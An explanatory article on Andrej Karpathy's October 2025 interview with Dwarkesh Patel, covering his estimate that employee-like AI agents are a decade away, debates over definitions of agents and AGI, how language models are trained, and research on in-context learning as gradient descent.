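# Andrej Karpathy's October 2025 claim that capable AI agents are a decade away

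## The speaker, the podcast and the technology in October 2025

On 17 October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and founding member of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Karpathy said that AI agents good enough to replace an employee were about ten years away. An agent is, roughly, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Executives across the industry had spent that year announcing that agents had arrived. Patel titled the episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence. Karpathy uses the term as he remembers OpenAI first using it, to mean a system that does any economically valuable task at human level or better.

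His reasons were mostly technical. He thought language models remembered nothing from one task to the next, learned from very little feedback, handled novel code badly, and would become reliable only slowly. He also expected that even successful AI would not change the economy's growth rate. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of how engineers built and used language models in 2025, and of Karpathy's earlier work.

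### Karpathy and Patel

Karpathy studied computer science and physics at the University of Toronto, where he attended Geoffrey Hinton's classes. Hinton was a pioneer of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of rules that a programmer writes. Few people in AI worked on them then. According to the career summary on his website, Karpathy did his doctorate at Stanford from 2011 to 2015 under Fei-Fei Li, working on networks for images and language. He also designed CS231n, the university's first course on deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. Enrolment in CS231n grew from 150 in 2015 to 750 in 2017.

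Karpathy was a research scientist at OpenAI from 2015 to 2017. His project there, part of an effort called Universe, tried to build an agent that could operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, much like the agents OpenAI was selling a decade later. He told Patel that the project came far too early. The network pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Karpathy concluded that a language model had to come first.

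At Tesla, where he was director of AI from 2017 to 2022, he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system. When he left in July 2022, Fortune (2022) described him as the public face of the company's self-driving programme. He went back to OpenAI in 2023, built a team that worked partly on generating artificial training data, and left again in 2024. An older copy of Karpathy's site records what came next: Eureka Labs, an education company, which he was still running at the time of the interview. (He joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic in May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

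Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* credits him with a rare standing in research, industry and education. His teaching probably counted for most among engineers, many of whom had learned deep learning from CS231n or his YouTube lectures. He also publishes small programs that reduce a technique to its core. One of them, micrograd, shows how a neural network learns in about 100 lines of Python. He coined the term "vibe coding" for the practice of telling a model what one wants and letting it write the program. He had tried to build an agent himself, and in October 2025 he was independent and had none to sell. But he had also been outside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, for more than a year. He conceded in the interview that the labs were fairly closed and that he could not know what they were doing.

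Patel interviews scientists and historians at length. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, put his audience at over a million followers. In June 2025 Patel had published an essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. In the interview he repeatedly returned to continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after it is deployed and retains what it learns, as an employee does on the job.

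### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In 2025, engineers built these models in stages.

Pre-training came first and was the largest stage. Engineers ran the network over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and at each position compared its prediction with the token that followed. If the model had given that token a probability *p*, the penalty was −log *p*, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. A procedure called gradient descent then shifted each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that reduced the penalty. In the interview, Patel gave the example of a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which was trained on about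 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which can only continue text. If it is given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because the internet also contains lists of questions.

To turn the pre-trained model into an assistant, engineers trained it further on a much smaller set of texts formatted as conversations. A short round of this fine-tuning was enough to make the model conversational, and it kept the knowledge it had gained in pre-training. Karpathy recalled being astonished by InstructGPT, the OpenAI work that convinced him this was possible.

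This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning, the next stage, requires only a way to score results. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model might produce a hundred separate attempts, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. If three are correct, training raises the probability of every token in those three. The method suits tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics, or code that either passes its tests or fails them, and it can lead a model to solutions that no person has written down. Labs used it to produce "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Every notable lab released at least one in 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison's review of the year, excerpted in Tsai's *The Year in LLMs*.

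*Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reproduces a post in which Karpathy summarized the stages of training: pre-training is for knowledge, and the later stages are for habits. All of them work by changing the model's weights. Karpathy had just worked through the whole sequence by hand to build nanochat, which he released days before the interview. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code build a small imitation of ChatGPT from start to finish.

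A model's weights normally stayed fixed once it went into service. The context window, the text a model can attend to at one time, held what the user typed, any documents and the model's earlier replies. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the context window to working memory. In his example, a model asked about a book by the biochemist Nick Lane gives a roughly correct answer, but its answers get much better if the user pastes in the chapter.

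Patel quantified the difference using Llama 3. Its weights store about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens of training text, while it holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in the context window, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space and give little indication of how much of it holds anything useful. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that training compresses text so dramatically, arguing that most tokens contain little that is new.

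A context window lasts only as long as the session. In his June 2025 talk to students and founders, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy compared the models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. A new colleague goes home, sleeps, and gets to know the organisation over months, whereas a language model with fixed weights and an empty window starts every session from the same point.

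### From chatbot to agent

Willison had long avoided the word "agent" because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He had collected 211 definitions from Twitter users, which a model sorted into 13 groups. By September 2025 he thought that engineers, at least, had converged on a meaning. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

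A developer lists the tools the model may use, such as a web search, a command line or a file editor, in its context window. The model then outputs a request to use a tool instead of an answer. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. The model reads the result and outputs its next request, repeating the process until it reaches the goal or another stopping condition. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, read the error message, open the relevant file, change two lines and run the tests again. Earlier steps remain in the context window, which gives the agent a short-term memory of the job. However, the model's weights do not change, so what the agent works out in one session is lost by the next unless a person or an extra tool has saved it.

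Outside engineering, people still used the word "agent" loosely. Willison (2025) noted with some irritation that OpenAI's press material in October 2025 still described an agent as a system that can work independently on a user's behalf. Business people often meant a replacement for a member of staff. Willison called such agents science fiction, arguing that human staff can take responsibility for what they do and learn from their mistakes. Karpathy's usage was closer to that of business people, since he meant something one would hire as an employee or an intern. Much of the later disagreement about his estimate stems from this difference in meaning.

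### Agents in 2025 and the "year of agents"

The slogan Karpathy was answering came from several people. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) quoted the passage from a longer blog post. Later that month, at Davos, OpenAI's product chief Kevin Weil said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms or booking a restaurant. The headline of the Axios report, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), is more succinct than any of his quoted remarks. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also used the phrase, according to Roytburg.

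Karpathy told Patel that he was not sure whom he was contradicting. Mowshowitz names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Blockchain.News' *2025 is the Year of AI Agents* (2025) gives this some support, attributing the slogan to a Brockman post on X in a report dated 6 October, eleven days before the interview came out. But that post cannot have first provoked Karpathy, because he had already objected to the slogan in his June talk and offered "the decade of agents" in its place. Even earlier, at a conference for AI engineers, Wang (2025), in *Why Agent Engineering*, had listed Brockman, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those promoting the idea, so Karpathy was responding to a widespread view more than to one person.

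The first products were modest. Two days after Weil's remarks, OpenAI released a preview of Operator, an agent that types and clicks in a web browser. Axios' *AI+* (2025) contrasted the industry's talk of saving lives and reimagining education with what Operator offered, a slightly easier way to buy concert tickets and order groceries. In July OpenAI followed Operator with ChatGPT agent, which also operated a browser. Wang asked developers to stop demonstrating agents that book flights, because he wanted to choose his own flights. He thought two kinds of agent had already found a real market by early 2025, for programming and for customer support, and he added "deep research" tools, which search the web for several minutes and write up what they find.

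Coding agents were the most advanced. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both less than a year old, could read a project, change it and run the result. Karpathy used them daily and called them extremely impressive. Programmers could also choose how much work to give a model. In the code editor Cursor, they could accept a suggested completion, have a model rewrite a selected passage or a whole file, or let it work freely across the entire project. Karpathy called this range the autonomy slider.

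AI models were used much less outside programming. Patel observed that coding dominated what the labs earned from selling other companies access to their models, which is odd for a technology that its makers describe as general. Karpathy explained that programming consists of text and that programmers had already built tools for checking changes to it, such as displays that mark added and deleted lines, while no such tools existed for slides. Patel was not fully persuaded, because he had tried using models to rewrite transcripts and pick out clips, tasks that involve only text, and had found them of little use. Karpathy admitted that he had no very good answer. He said that even Claude Code and Codex still felt to him like elementary school pupils, even though they could pass doctoral-level quizzes.

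Whether 2025 had been the year of agents therefore depended on which agents one meant. The day after the interview, Willison's post on the episode (2025), also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, gave both answers: coding agents were "here already", while agents that learn on the job and replace people were definitely not coming that year. Mowshowitz thought the slogan premature, and defensible at best for coding; 2026 might deserve it more. A year after Altman's prediction the press was treating it as a failure that called for an explanation, in articles such as Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* and Palazzolo and Muppidi's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*

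### The order of the interview

The conversation runs to about two hours and 25 minutes. It opens with the ten-year estimate. The first half hour also covers the comparison of language models with ghosts and the question of memory. Karpathy then describes how little the coding agents helped him with nanochat, and what that implies for the idea that AI will soon automate its own development. From about the fortieth minute he criticises reinforcement learning, and he and Patel then discuss how people learn and why models get worse when they train on their own output.

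A little after the first hour, they discuss which jobs AI might take over, then superintelligence and economic growth, where they disagree most openly. They then spend ten minutes on the evolution of intelligence and culture. From 1:43 to 1:56, they discuss self-driving cars and the years Karpathy spent on them at Tesla. The last half hour is about education and Eureka Labs.

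## What was predicted and how the ten years were reached

People have quoted Karpathy's ten years in support of three different forecasts: that 2025 opened a "decade of agents", that agents fit to replace an employee were about ten years off, and that AGI was a decade away. Karpathy explicitly made both forecasts about agents, while the AGI forecast comes from Patel's title for the interview. Each forecast has a different standard of success, so an event could refute one without refuting the others.

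### Three forecasts with one number

The slogan predates the rest of the prediction. On 23 January 2025, the day OpenAI released Operator, Karpathy wrote on X that 2025 to 2035 would be the decade of agents. The post, which the consultancy Global Advisors reproduces, was enthusiastic and predicted that people would "spin up organizations of Operators" for long-running tasks, even running a whole company. By June he was using the phrase as a warning, and Wang's summary of his talk that month contrasted it with "AGI 2027", the expectation of AGI within about two years. When Patel asked about the slogan in October, Karpathy said that existing agents would keep improving and that "we'll be working with these things for a decade". This describes a long period of work, so it could turn out true even if an agent good enough to replace an employee arrived in 2028, because engineers would go on improving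 it.

The estimate came a moment later, when Patel asked what would take a decade. "Actually making it work," Karpathy replied. He told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or an intern, and asked when Patel would rather give work to Claude or Codex than to the people he employed. Karpathy said Patel would not do so yet because the models lacked intelligence, handled images and sound too poorly, could not operate a computer, and did not remember what people told them. He estimated that working through those issues would take about a decade. His technical arguments in the rest of the interview mostly support this forecast.

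The episode and its first chapter are both titled "AGI is still a decade away." In that chapter Karpathy applies the ten-year estimate to agents. He defines AGI only about 40 minutes after the chapter ends, in answer to a different question. In Fortune, *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) reported the estimate as a wait for agents, and a day later Roytburg reported it as a forecast about AGI. In a post soon after the interview, Karpathy also treated ten years as a timeline for AGI.

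An agent hired for a particular job is a smaller achievement than a system that can do any job, so it is odd for both to be ten years away. Mowshowitz thought a decade was "an eternity" to wait for working agents, but less crazy, though still slow, as a timeline for full AGI. He wondered whether Karpathy's idea of an agent was so demanding that it amounted to AGI.

### What counts as AGI, and what counts as an agent

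Karpathy said he had kept to OpenAI's early definition of AGI while other people invented new ones. That definition covers "any economically valuable task", which literally includes physical work such as lifting boxes. Most people now leave physical work out, and Karpathy accepted this but called it "a pretty major concession". He guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge work that someone could do from home, which would still be worth a few trillion dollars in the United States alone. He also said that automation would reach physical work some time after digital work. AGI under the original definition should therefore arrive later than employee-like agents that work only at a computer.

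Mowshowitz thought the guess was much too low. He cited a 2012 McKinsey finding that knowledge workers made up 31% of American workers in 2010, and asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet for a breakdown. The answer was 30% to 35% pure knowledge work, 12% to 17% purely manual work, and the rest mixed. Mowshowitz counted half of the mixed work as knowledge work, which brought the total to about 60%. He also assumed that knowledge work is worth twice as much as other work, which made its share of economic value 120 parts out of 160, or 75%.

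The halving and the doubling are rough assumptions, and the 75% isn't directly comparable to Karpathy's 10% to 20%, which covers only work that is digital from start to finish. The comparable number in Mowshowitz's calculation is the 30% to 35%, about twice Karpathy's guess. The rest of the 75% comes from jobs that combine records with physical work, such as nursing or site management. An AI system could take over a nurse's records without replacing the nurse. Mowshowitz's 75% is therefore more useful for estimating how much work AI could affect, and Karpathy's figure for estimating how many whole jobs an agent confined to a computer could fill.

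Other critics rejected Karpathy's definition of AGI. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler (2025) responded to people who took the interview as proof that forecasts of AGI within a few years had failed. He accepted that Karpathy's was a good "pure definition" but thought it was the wrong one to use now, and argued that such debates usually depend on definitions. Someone who expects AGI in three years, and defines it as a system that can do the work of an average office worker, may not disagree with Karpathy about the technology.

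People also define "agent" differently. The day before he heard the interview, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, based on his own definition of an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop. In his post on the episode, he attributed the apparent conflict to Karpathy's different definition.

A coding agent might receive a ticket, a written description of one change to a program, for work that would take a skilled programmer a day. The agent finishes it and the tests pass, but the next morning it remembers nothing about the project and someone has to brief it again. This system is clearly an agent under Willison's definition, because its loop has a goal and a stopping point, and the context window holds all the memory it needs to finish. Under that definition, long-term memory is an extra that developers can add as another set of tools. The system also fits the looser description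 in OpenAI's press pack, since it works independently on a user's behalf.

An agent without lasting memory fails one part of Karpathy's standard but could meet another. He listed lasting memory among the missing abilities, and in his June talk he said that a context window wiped every morning makes it "really problematic to go to work". But he had introduced the subject by asking whether one would prefer the agent to an employee. A manager who spends half an hour on a briefing and gets back a day's programming might well prefer the agent to an intern, who needs briefing too. The same manager would keep the employee if the job depended on knowing why the team rejected a similar design last spring. Employers could therefore prefer agents for some jobs years before anyone solves continual learning, and Karpathy never said how many such jobs there would have to be before he would count agents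 as working.

### Why ten years and not one or fifty

Patel pressed Karpathy on the number, saying he could see what the models lacked but had no idea whether continual learning would take five, ten or fifty years. Karpathy answered that he was relying on intuition. He had spent about 15 years in AI research and industry, watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The remaining problems seemed to him "tractable" but hard. When he averaged everything out, he said, the answer "just feels like a decade".

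Karpathy gave no range or probabilities, so it is unclear whether ten years was his median or the date by which he would be fairly confident, and what he was averaging. If an employee-like agent needs several separate advances, it arrives when the last of them does, so the average of their dates is too early. If, for illustration, four abilities are missing and each independently has an even chance of arriving within five years, the chance that all four arrive by then is one in sixteen, or about 6%. If the yearly odds for each stay constant, the chance of having all four reaches one half after roughly 13 years. Someone could therefore be fairly optimistic about every problem on Karpathy's list and still expect to wait a decade.

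However, the calculation depends on treating the four problems as independent. A better underlying model might improve memory, computer use and reasoning at once, which would bring the date forward. A workaround that made it unnecessary to solve one of the four would also do so. An experienced researcher's intuition may account for such connections better than a formula does, but outsiders cannot check it, and Karpathy presented his estimate only as intuition.

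Karpathy's argument relies more on failed predictions than on averaging. Late in the interview, he said he had heard very reputable people get timelines wrong throughout his career. One of his examples was Hinton's forecast that AI would replace radiologists, whose profession has since grown. Similar mistakes were made before his career began. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker that reviewed historical forecasts about AI, cites a 1983 account of researchers in the 1950s and 1960s who believed that great chess playing held the essence of human intellect. The computers that later beat the world's best chess players were not much use for anything else.

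Mowshowitz doubted that Karpathy's 15 years in AI support the conclusion he draws from them. Some people have always predicted AGI in three years, and they have been wrong. But Mowshowitz judged that progress had far exceeded what people generally expected since 2017, when the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, arrived. Forecasts that came too early are easier to remember than advances nobody forecast, because those advances left no failed prediction behind. Past over-optimism is a good reason to distrust a two-year timeline, but deciding whether to replace it with five, ten or thirty years would require counting both the forecasts that were too early and the advances that came sooner than expected.

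### Attempts to build agents too early

Karpathy also drew a more specific lesson from experience, that researchers had already tried to build agents before the necessary parts existed. He divided the history into three periods. After a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, researchers trained a separate network for each task, such as classifying pictures or translating sentences. Around 2013, some of them began trying to build systems that act as well as perceive, using reinforcement learning to train networks to play Atari video games. The third period was that of large language models.

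For several years, much of the field worked on reinforcement learning in games, hoping that mastering enough of them would lead towards general intelligence. Karpathy called this a misstep, one that early OpenAI shared. He was suspicious of the approach at the time, because he wanted something more like an accountant and did not see how games would lead to one. He tried instead to build an agent that used web pages, within OpenAI's Universe.

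It failed because reinforcement learning needs occasional success to learn from. An Atari game awards points often enough that a network pressing buttons at random will sometimes score, and training can then reinforce whatever it did. A web form gives no reward until the whole task is complete. If a task takes ten correct actions in a row, and a random choice is right one time in twenty, an untrained agent will complete it about once in ten trillion attempts. Karpathy said such a project would "burn a forest" in computing and never work. The network had no prior training to help it interpret what was on the screen. A language model has already learned from its training text what a search box is and what usually follows a click on "submit", so its early attempts succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Developers in 2025 therefore built computer-using agents on top of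 language models.

Karpathy concluded that people had repeatedly gone after "the full thing too early", and that the agents of 2025, though far more competent, might still be missing parts. The history gives good reason to think that some abilities have to come before others. It also includes a delay about as long as the one he predicted, since roughly eight years passed between Universe in 2016 and Operator in January 2025.

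Mowshowitz accepted the point about starting too soon but argued that once the groundwork exists, new abilities tend to follow quickly and without much extra work. The same eight years can support his view, because for most of them no language model was strong enough to build on, and a commercial agent that used a web browser came a little over two years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The forecast depends on whether the agents of 2025 lacked a foundation, as Universe did, or already had one and needed mainly engineering. Karpathy thought the foundation still lacked at least continual learning, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

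### The digit recogniser of 1989

Patel asked whether AI in ten years would still use something like a transformer. Karpathy answered with a rule of thumb he called "translation invariance in time". A translation-invariant law holds equally well wherever one starts measuring, so by analogy the next ten years will change AI about as much as the last ten did. In 2015 the leading networks were convolutional ones, which scan an image with small filters, and the transformer did not exist, but researchers were already training large networks by gradient descent. He expected them to still be doing so in 2035, with different details and everything much bigger.

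He supported this with an experiment. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes, perhaps the earliest practical use of a network trained from end to end in the modern way. Karpathy rebuilt it and described the work in a March 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images appear to be lost, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection.

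LeCun's team reported 102 errors on 2,007 test digits, a rate of 5.00%. Karpathy's reconstruction made 82. He then kept the data and network size fixed and updated the training methods one at a time.

| Change, added to those in the rows above | Passes through the training images | Test errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern penalty for wrong answers (cross-entropy) | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
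| Modern rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, with simpler artificial neurons (ReLU) | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Like the shifted images, it discourages the network from memorising its examples. Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors but required almost four times as much training. Karpathy then began to run out of ideas. A small transformer for images did no better than the old design. More data did help: with about 50,000 training images, the network made 54 errors without the new methods and 24 with them. He thought that much further improvement would require a larger network and therefore a larger computer.

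In the interview, Karpathy concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together, and that their contributions are "surprisingly equal". When asked later whether he expected any giant paradigm shift, he said he mostly did not, and that he expected "everything plus 20%".

The gains he measured were less even. Shifting the images, together with the longer training it required, accounted for 29 of the 50 errors removed, while the new penalty slightly increased the number of test errors. He tested each change on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have divided the credit differently. But extra data alone removed a third of the errors from a network whose design and training method dated from 1989. The experiment supports the view that any one kind of improvement eventually runs out, but it does not show that progress stops unless every kind improves.

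The 2022 post also contains a forecast relevant to the ten-year estimate. Assuming that the lessons of the exercise would hold for another 33 years, Karpathy concluded that the networks of 2055 would be basically the same as those of 2022, only some ten million times larger. In the extreme case, people in 2055 would ask a giant network, in English, to do a task instead of training one for it. ChatGPT made that ordinary within eight months, about three decades ahead of his date, though the method had stayed much the same, as he predicted. Slow change in methods is therefore weak evidence about when a particular ability will arrive.

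### Whether 2025–2035 will resemble 2015–2025

Karpathy brought up translation invariance to explain what AI would look like in 2035, but he did not derive his ten-year estimate from it. Mowshowitz still suspected the idea was the real source of his disagreement with Karpathy, and criticized it in two places.

Mowshowitz first denied that every component has to improve. He imagined keeping the architecture or the optimiser of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and applying modern techniques and budgets to everything else. He did not state the result, but evidently expected a far better model than GPT-3. He accepted that improving everything at once is more efficient, but argued that a developer can make up for one weak component by spending more on the others. The experiment with the larger set of digits supports this on a tiny scale. The argument is weaker against Karpathy's list of missing abilities,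 since no amount of extra spending on image recognition will give a model a memory. A missing ability needs a specific workaround, such as a context window long enough to hold everything an employee would have learned.

"Everything plus 20%" does not imply slow progress either. If data, hardware, software and algorithms each improve by 20% and the gains multiply, the total roughly doubles, because 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07. Ten such rounds give a factor of almost 1,500. Karpathy did not say how long one round takes, so the phrase cannot be turned into a date. Doubling the inputs also does not double what a model can do, as the digit recogniser shows.

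Mowshowitz's more important objection was that progress is accelerating. Companies were investing far more in AI in 2025 than in 2015, and AI had begun to speed up AI research, so he thought it "rather crazy" to expect the coming decade to resemble the last one. He also cited a longer history in which the intervals between great changes shrink from billions of years before multicellular life to single years between the first useful general AI and GPT-5. This argument is weaker, because anyone listing milestones today will pick more of them from recent times. The growth in investment is a stronger reason, although it could slow if money or electricity ran short.

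Even at a constant rate, progress over the next decade would be large. The decade from 2015 began with networks that labelled photographs and ended with agents that could write and run software. Another advance of that size might carry agents well past the level of an employee, or it might fall short because memory turns out to be unusually hard. The rule can't be used to predict which will happen without some measure of how much progress is still needed. Karpathy did not expect progress to be smooth. He told Patel that he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" and expected more, since they arrive with "almost surprising regularity".

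Within two months of the prediction, agents made a jump that Karpathy himself recognised. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that agents, particularly Claude and Codex, crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025 and set off a phase change in software engineering. Early in 2026 he also wrote that programming had changed "not gradually" but in that one month (quoted in Willison, 2026), though Willison dated the change to November. Such a jump fits badly with steady gains of 20%, although steady gains can still produce one if a slightly lower failure rate makes an agent worth using.

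The podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, opinion was swinging back toward shorter ones. He then reviewed the new evidence of acceleration and found it impressive but less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complicated real-world tasks. The December change also concerned coding agents, which were already agents in Willison's sense. It made them much better at finishing the task they were given that day, but did not by itself remove the need to brief them again the next day.

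## Why language models are compared to ghosts and not to animals

When Patel asked why an AI should not learn everything from scratch, as animals seem to, Karpathy answered that the labs were building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. Language models learn by imitating what people have written, while animals evolved, so he saw no reason to expect both to have the same strengths and weaknesses. He had worked out the comparison two weeks earlier, in response to another of Patel's guests.

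### The reply to Sutton

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, told Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. Patel's summary, published with the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), is that models cannot learn on the job, however large they become, and that a system able to do so would not need a separate training phase. Sutton wanted a machine that learns as a squirrel does, by acting in the world and seeing what happens.

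The criticism was awkward for the labs because their researchers revere Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and judge ideas by whether they improve simply with more computing power. They assumed that language models passed this test. Karpathy's reply, *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), conceded much of Sutton's case. People wrote the pre-training text, which is limited. People also choose the fine-tuning examples and adjust the mix of problems for reinforcement learning. Nobody has a single algorithm that could learn on its own once released into the world.

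Karpathy was not sure that such an algorithm exists. Those who think it does usually offer two examples. One is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Karpathy considered Go too simple and closed to reveal much about the real world, and called it a harder version of tic-tac-toe. The other example is animals, but Karpathy pointed out that a zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It would not get far if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, so most of the skill must be in place at birth. He suspected that much of what people call learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

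Developers have a similar problem at the start, as Karpathy's failed web agent had shown. They cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a model to predict text from the internet, which adjusts its billions of weights enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Karpathy called this "our crappy evolution". The method is unnatural, since animals watch one another but almost never have their actions dictated to them. The closest case he could think of was an adult moving a child's hand to show how a spoon works.

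Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, defends the same shortcut. He agrees with Sutton that babies and animals do not learn by imitation, but argues that if we threw away what nature and humanity have already learned, recovering it would take an enormous amount of computation. That is a good reason to begin with text, but it does not rule out a model that then learns from experience as an animal does. Karpathy thought developers might well be able to push their ghosts in that direction. He attached "double digit percent uncertainty" to his views and welcomed people working on Sutton's programme.

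### What fits into three gigabytes of DNA

In the interview Karpathy went further and said that evolution must have some way of encoding the weights of a brain in DNA. Patel objected that DNA doesn't have room for them. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, and a common estimate is that the brain has 100 trillion connections, which would leave one bit of DNA for roughly every 4,000 connections. By comparison, the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. Patel concluded that evolution had found a learning algorithm, which the animal then uses to learn during its life.

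Karpathy agreed that the weights themselves are not in the DNA and that some "miraculous compression" must be going on, which includes compressing learning algorithms. Patel also suggested that evolution passes on a way to acquire knowledge, while pre-training passes on the knowledge itself. If so, the analogy would fail for the ability to learn on the job, which Patel thought agents lacked.

Mowshowitz thought this underrated evolution, which in his view supplies a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. This is consistent with Patel's count because a short recipe can generate a large and regular structure, much as a few lines of code can draw an intricate pattern. A genome too small to hold a map of the savannah may still encode a zebra's ability to gallop. Patel's count does rule out inheriting a great mass of unrelated facts, which is roughly what a language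 model gets from the internet.

Evolution and pre-training also change different things. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope was arguing against a different claim, that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead as human civilisation did. He pointed out that the animals of one generation carry out many billions of steps of learning between them, and then die. Evolution can only adjust what the next generation starts with, whereas gradient descent alters the working weights directly, and everyone who uses the model afterwards starts from the result. In that respect pre-training looks at least as much like one very long education as like evolution.

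### Knowledge and a way of learning

Karpathy replied to Patel's second point that pre-training does two separate things. The model picks up facts, and it also becomes intelligent, because predicting text well requires procedures as well as facts. Suppose a web page lists English words with their translations into a language the model has barely seen. To predict the next line, the model has to work out from the earlier lines how the spelling changes. Training on many pages with such patterns produces small circuits that nobody programmed, groups of weights that carry out a general routine for finding a pattern in the context window and continuing it. Researchers call this in-context learning.

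If this is right, pre-training also passes on a way of learning, and the comparison with evolution still holds. Karpathy suspected that knowing so many facts hinders models by making them rely too heavily on what the internet already contains. He wanted to remove most of the facts and keep what he called the cognitive core. Mowshowitz doubted that the core could be separated from the knowledge so neatly. He thought a version of himself with the same raw intelligence and much less knowledge would be "effectively kind of dumb".

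Patel granted that models seem most intelligent when they work something out in context, for example when they go back to correct a mistake. He added that gradient descent produces in-context learning but is a different process, just as evolution produced human learning but is different from it. Karpathy was not so sure, and recalled a paper in which a transformer, shown pairs of numbers that lay on a line, appeared to run a small gradient descent internally.

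### Gradient descent inside a transformer

His description closely matches *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which studies linear regression, the task of finding a straight-line rule that connects inputs to outputs. The context contains *N* examples, each an input *x*ᵢ with its answer *y*ᵢ, followed by a new input *x* with no answer. The learner has to find *W* in the rule *y* = *Wx*.

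An ordinary program could start from *W* = 0 and take one step of gradient descent to reduce the average squared error. With a step size of η, the prediction for the new input becomes

*Wx* = (η/*N*) × the sum over all examples of *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*).

Each known answer counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new one, measured by the product of the two inputs. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the step size is 0.4, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6, the right answer.

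Attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, computes a very similar sum. It scores how well each earlier token matches the current one and adds up the tokens' contributions according to those scores. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore worked out by hand a set of weights that makes a single attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. The layer's own weights never change, and the *W* being learned exists only implicitly, in the numbers passing through the network.

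They then trained a layer from scratch on a stream of random regression problems, each with ten examples, to see whether training would find the same solution. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of the hand-built layer. After a simple rescaling, they could average the two layers' weights without increasing the error, which is good evidence that both layers used the same method rather than just reaching similar answers. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps because they had also learned to transform the data between steps, which sped up the descent.

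Others have since extended the result. Most early work concerned a single hidden step of gradient descent, but *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies transformers that must find *W* itself over several steps. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) cites a proof that transformers can also carry out other standard methods in context, including least squares and ridge regression.

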